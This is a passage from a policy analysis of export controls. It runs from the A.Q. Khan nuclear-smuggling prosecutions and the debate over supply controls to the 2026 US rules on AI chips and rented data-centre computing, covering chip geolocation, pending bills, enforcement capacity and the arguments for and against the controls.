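Lerch also had to pay 3.5 million euros, roughly what the authorities thought he had earned, according to a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop. Such a payment only cancels the profit, so his main punishment was the time in detention. Tahir had said that Lerch received 28 million euros. If so, Lerch gave up only an eighth of it, though Tahir's figure may include the cost of the equipment.

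All six people convicted over Libya in these cases pleaded guilty or made a deal. Prosecutors had to offer concessions because they could not count on winning a contested trial. The Swiss judges openly disliked the Tinners' bargain, which by their estimate set the sentence at 20% of the maximum penalty, but they accepted it because a full trial might have collapsed. By their count, the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, mostly from Tahir. Nobody could establish how much was left because most of the financial records had been destroyed.

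Extradition was no help against Khan himself. A fugitive's home country often controls the evidence as well as the suspect. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Dutch prosecutors could neither serve Khan with a summons nor obtain the documents he had taken to Pakistan.

Enforcement was also slow. German authorities seized Piffl's last consignment of unfinished centrifuge parts in 1993, but he did not go to prison until 1998, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. Slebos had been buying for Khan since the 1970s, but Stop Wapenhandel's *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman marks decades of failed Dutch export* (2009) describes the appeal ruling as his first prison sentence.

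Albright and Rietz still see the Swiss verdict as a strong deterrent. That seems too optimistic, given their own view that most of the network's members were not punished enough. Urs Tinner did spend more than four years in custody, which many engineers would consider a severe punishment. But he and his brother had helped the CIA, and they were held for longer than almost anyone else in the network. Other smugglers might conclude that they would gain little by informing.

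### Kemp's case against supply controls

All these tools assume that denying a country foreign goods makes a difference. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, challenged this in a 2014 article in the journal *International Security*. He argued that basic centrifuges are mid-twentieth-century machines, and that small teams in several countries had built them with fairly ordinary equipment and little foreign help. Kemp concluded that supply controls cannot stop a determined state, and that governments should address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

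Iran and Libya, both customers of Khan's network, complicate this argument. Albright and Hinderstein think it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network's help. Libya had money, designs and a supplier who offered continuing technical assistance, yet it never got a plant running. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that Libya would have needed another four or five years even if nobody had exposed the network.

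Kemp's defenders could reply that Libya ordered a more difficult machine than it needed and lacked the engineers to build a simpler one. That is reasonable, but if every country that fails is judged not to have been determined or capable enough, no failure can count against the claim. Many of the governments that worry others most may also lack skilled engineers, and controls can make a difference to them.

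Pakistan's experience supports Kemp's conclusion more than it supports his reasoning. Controls did not stop Pakistan from building a bomb, but it succeeded largely by buying abroad, through gaps that better enforcement might have closed. It paid higher prices, as Russia now does when it buys controlled goods from China, and this is good evidence that controls raise costs. Higher prices will not stop a government that badly wants a weapon, but they may reduce how many weapons it can afford.

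Evidence that controls cause delay is weaker because other causes are hard to rule out. The Wisconsin Project gives the example of Iran's drone programme. In 2005 and 2006 Iran probably obtained as many as 34 German Limbach engines through front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan. In December 2014 it displayed an attack drone resembling the later Shahed-136, but the design was not seen in public again until 2019. A shortage of engines or other parts may explain the gap, since each attack uses up an engine, but Iran could also have had technical or political reasons. By 2019 a Chinese company owned Limbach, which may have eased the shortage, though there is no proof that Limbach companies sold anything to Iran. If controls did cause the delay, they held Iran back for about five years, after which it built the drones in large numbers.

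Controls can also reveal what a country intends, because a buyer who cannot order openly has to use false names and odd routes that investigators may notice. This helps only if governments act on what they learn. Western intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme, but little happened for a decade. In Libya's case, governments did act, seizing the cargo of the ship BBC China.

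The evidence supports Kemp's claim that controls cannot be guaranteed to stop a capable and determined state. They can still be useful, because delay and early warning give other governments time to do what Kemp wants, which is to negotiate, apply pressure or change the buyer's mind. As his argument suggests, however, strict controls can push a state to give up on foreign suppliers and build everything at home, which leaves far fewer purchases to trace.

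## Controls on AI chips and rented computing

The US licence requirement for AI chips originally depended on where a chip was going. Smugglers evaded it by lying about the destination, and Chinese companies avoided it lawfully by using chips that stayed outside China. BIS has since widened its rules to cover who owns the buyer and, from 19 November 2026, who rents the computing power.

### The rules from 2023 to mid-2026

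BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, the October 2023 rule controls data-centre chips from 4,800 TPP upwards. The limit drops to 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area, which makes it harder to get round the rule by combining many small chips.

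The same rule introduced the headquarters test, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes as a worldwide licensing requirement. It applies to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule went much further. It would have required licences for exports to almost the whole world, with quotas by country and exceptions for small orders and trusted buyers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, objected that the rule covered mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" and disputed the government's claim that it would not affect most AI technology (SIA, 2025). BIS never enforced the rule.

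Policy towards China itself then loosened. In January 2026 BIS began to review sales of the H200 and similar chips case by case. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) lists the conditions: the sale must not reduce the supply available to American customers, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product.

Some of the buyers had a chance to comment on these conditions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) cites a congressional summary of testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. He said the Commerce Department had shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies. Governments often consult firms affected by a rule, but these conditions were supposed to restrain the firms that suggested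 the edits. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of their changes.

In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the headquarters test still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended. In July it allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips in the country without a licence. Dubai was the main hub of Khan's network, and Iranian buyers have used the Emirates more recently. BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion, so a country's access to chips depends on diplomacy as well as on its record as a transit point.

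### The data-centre rule of November 2026

Under the November rule on rented computing power, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or the other embargoed places. The rule took effect immediately, though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

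It takes 758 H100 chips to exceed the threshold, since 12 million divided by an H100's rating of 15,832 is 757.96. BIS did not express the threshold as a number of chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) includes the same calculation for other hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
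| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. The new limit also applies to the computing power that Chinese customers can use, whereas the old one applied to what a customer bought.

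The best-known Chinese leases are far above the limit. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta are B200s, they total about 83 million TPP, or seven times the limit. On the same assumption, Datasection's 5,000 chips near Osaka total 180 million.

A tenant just below the limit, with 757 H100s, could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. DeepSeek has said that training V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take the same tenant more than ten years if the chips averaged 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The threshold therefore blocks the largest training runs but allows tenants to train smaller models and run finished ones.

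Splitting a large lease between buildings does not avoid the rule if the sites work together. BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says include sites whose only link is sharing workloads over a network. Training one model at several sites would almost certainly count, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. But a finished model can run separately at each site, so a company might be able to rent 700 H100s in each of several places if the sites did not share work.

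### Checks on the data centre's customers

A company selling AI chips to a data centre must now obtain the data centre's own records of screening its tenants, including whether owners in embargoed countries directly or indirectly control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will presume that the seller knew about a forbidden use of the chips unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

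This weakens a defence that private networks have long relied on. Khan's suppliers could say nobody had told them what the parts were for, whereas a server maker that gets no answer from a data centre now has to stop the sale. But buyers can still give false answers, and a seller that checked only Megaspeed's share register would have learned little about who ran the company.

The rule also applies when a company from outside the embargoed countries rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese developer. Holland & Knight notes that an exporter with reason to know of such an arrangement needs a licence, so the exporter may have to ask what the tenants are working on as well as who they are.

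The obligation continues after delivery. If an operator starts using chips it already has to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs authorisation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American-owned data centres abroad get no exemption. Operators already providing "significant" computing power to such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS did not define "significant", but A&O Shearman suggests that it probably includes anything over 12 million TPP.

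The only exemption is for "commercial recommender systems" that rank or suggest products and content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. Compliance will be hard to check from outside, because an operator could switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a chatbot. Counting servers would not show this, so an inspector would need the operator's records of what the chips were doing.

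National Law Review identifies a larger gap, which is that a Chinese company can still rent chips in an American data centre without a licence under this rule, because those chips have not been exported. The review policy also favours renting over buying, because BIS will consider licences for data centres case by case but still presumes that it will refuse exports to China of chips more powerful than the H200 class.

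### BIS's new reading of the old rule

BIS also asserted that much of this renting had been illegal since 2023. The headquarters test covers chips exported "for an entity" based in an embargoed country, and most companies took "entity" to mean the company that received the chips. When it introduced the November rule, BIS said the phrase had always included a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It told companies to report their own past violations.

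This reading could affect arrangements like Datasection's. If Tencent is the only user in Osaka, as press reports say, the export would have needed a licence from the start. The approval Datasection says it received would protect the company only if it also covered Tencent.

The claim that the rule always meant this is hard to accept. BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it regulate remote access but has not become law. WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed new powers, and doubts whether existing law authorises every part of the November rule.

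A court might uphold the licence requirement for new shipments more readily than the rest of the rule, since a government that can refuse an export can ask what the goods will be used for. BIS has a weaker case for regulating what a foreign operator does with chips it already owns, and a still weaker one for penalising leases from 2024. There also seems to have been disagreement within the government, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and agencies don't usually say this about their own regulations.

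### Licences for Malaysia and four other countries

A separate part of the November rule requires a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and can add other countries to the list. When it reviews an application, it will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators, according to National Law Review (2026).

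Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports naming the parties, their parents, the product and the quantity. The reports could help investigators spot a company that buys more than its premises can support. In the Keelung case, comparing the order with the data centre's electricity supply would have exposed the mismatch.

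Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use to the government, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips use a lot of electricity, so a site that has imported thousands but draws little power has either left them switched off or sent them elsewhere.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

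Paper checks would matter less if a chip could show where it was. One method is to time its replies. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip answered. The time taken limits how far away it can be:

*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *p*)/2

Here *d* is the distance, *t* is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, *p* is the time the chip needs to sign, and *v* is the speed of the signal. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip travel time allows a distance of up to 100 kilometres. A cautious checker would use the speed of light in air, which raises this to 150 kilometres.

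If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip after five milliseconds of travel time, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,750 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. The method works less well near a border. The Chinese city of Nanning is about 330 kilometres from Hanoi, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about two milliseconds to be sure the chip was not in Nanning.

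Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply can narrow the estimate, as can using several servers and finding where their circles overlap. With enough servers, the method can usually identify the country or region, but not the building.

A smuggler cannot beat the test by disguising a chip's internet address, because the signal still has to travel to the chip and back. Slowing the reply makes the chip look further away. To fake a nearby location, he would have to extract the secret key and put it in a device in the permitted country, which is difficult if the chip protects the key well. He might also hide some of the distance by making the chip sign faster than expected. If the checker allows three milliseconds for signing and the chip takes one, the chip could be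 up to 300 kilometres further away than calculated.

A more common weakness is that a chip cannot respond if it is switched off, in a box, on a closed network or impounded by customs. Customers may leave new servers boxed for months, so a missing reply would at first prove little. Someone has to decide how long a chip may go without responding before it counts as missing, and what happens then. Even so, the test would expose dummies like those alleged in the Super Micro case, since a replica cannot sign a reply.

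In his Senate statement, Huang said Nvidia's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, would help to detect and prevent smuggling, but he did not explain how it works. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone. A voluntary system also depends on how hard the company looks for smuggling. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, said that Nvidia's export-control executives admitted to him in 2025 that they had not read news reports about smuggling methods that could defeat their safeguards.

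### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the Commerce Department would study further safeguards. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

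The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in export licences, much as it has in arms sales. The same House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the bill would require a licence for chips above one performance level and ban exports of chips above a higher level to countries of concern. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution. A president can veto a joint resolution, so in practice Congress would need a two-thirds majority to stop a sale the White House wanted.

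The outright ban would restrain a president more. The bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill in January and endorsed a complaint that it would limit Trump's options in dealing with China. By November the White House was contributing provisions on overseas data centres (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), although it had not endorsed the bill.

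On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to add both bills and the Match Act to the annual defence bill. The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the three bills had changed little in the negotiations. None was law in early December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

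Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, has passed the Senate but still needs a vote in the House. It would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay BIS about $252 million for illegal exports to China. Under the bill, a whistleblower's share of that would have been $25 million to $76 million.

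Whistleblower rewards are well suited to exposing private networks because many people, from warehouse workers to sales staff, see part of the scheme. But a reward paid out of fines is worth little when the offender is a shell company like Hao Global.

### How much BIS can check

BIS is small for the trade it oversees. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2024, when American companies exported roughly $2 trillion of goods, most of which needed no licence. The bureau had between 500 and 600 staff, and only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. It carried out more than a thousand inspections of foreign users a year, covering everything from machine tools to aircraft parts.

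An officer visiting a data centre also has to know what to look for. The officer can count boxes in an afternoon, but needs engineers and the operator's cooperation to switch on thousands of servers and read their serial numbers.

The November rule adds to BIS's work by requiring it to review licence applications for five more countries, decide by mid-February which existing leases may continue, and read the monthly reports. The rule also moves much of the checking to chip sellers, who have far more staff and can refuse to supply a customer who won't answer. This is a sensible response to a shortage of inspectors, but MKS Instruments' sales office and the Keelung case show that it can fail when the seller's own employees take part in the evasion.

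BIS has more success against large companies that have assets and want to keep exporting. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it announced penalties of $95 million against the software company Cadence, $252 million against Applied Materials and $36 million against the German manufacturer Bosch. The penalties total about twice the bureau's 2024 budget. Bosch had reported its own violations, and few smugglers will do the same.

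### The argument over what the controls achieve

Supporters of the controls argue that China cannot easily replace the chips and that its armed forces want them. Allen told NPR that billions of dollars' worth had reached China and that some had gone to military AI research organisations. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist. The purchase is evidence of demand but does not show how the university used the chips.

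Chinese companies' behaviour is better evidence that the controls hurt them. They asked for 3.4 million H200-class chips, negotiated the conditions and paid for computing power abroad. They would have had less reason to do this if they had good domestic alternatives. Some may have asked for more chips than they wanted because they expected BIS to approve only part of their order, so the shortage is probably smaller than 3.4 million chips.

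Nvidia argues that the United States benefits when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. The company has a clear financial interest, but the argument does not depend on it, because engineers who learn to write software for one company's chips are reluctant to switch. The immediate cost of export controls to Nvidia is harder to see. It told investors to expect no revenue from China, yet earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told senators that American companies should get the most advanced chips first. If those chips are in short supply, Nvidia can sell many of the ones it withholds from China to other buyers.

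Malaysia and its neighbours could make a different complaint. The new rule exempts American-owned recipients from the five-country licence, so a Malaysian data-centre company may wait for approval while an American competitor nearby does not. Under the rule, the United States may also respond with import restrictions to countries that tolerate evasion. The case for licences is strong for Malaysia and Singapore, since they were transit points or were named in several of the alleged smuggling routes. It is weaker for Brazil, which does not appear in any of the main prosecutions.

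The most serious objection to the controls is that they speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the hawks, because keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, a protected home market where it can grow and improve its products. Over ten years, this could matter more than the chips China goes without today.

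But Beijing was already protecting that market by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's weaker chips, so lifting the controls might not win back the customers. And while Huawei's factories are at their limit, the extra demand from a protected market mostly raises prices, though the profits can pay for expansion later. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment partly cause that limit, and the November rule further constrains supply by making it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign foundries.

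The objection is therefore stronger against a ban on chips alone than against a ban combined with controls on chipmaking equipment. Equipment controls need the cooperation of the allies that make the machines. The Dutch company ASML, which makes some of the most important machines, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the Match Act would cost it much of that.
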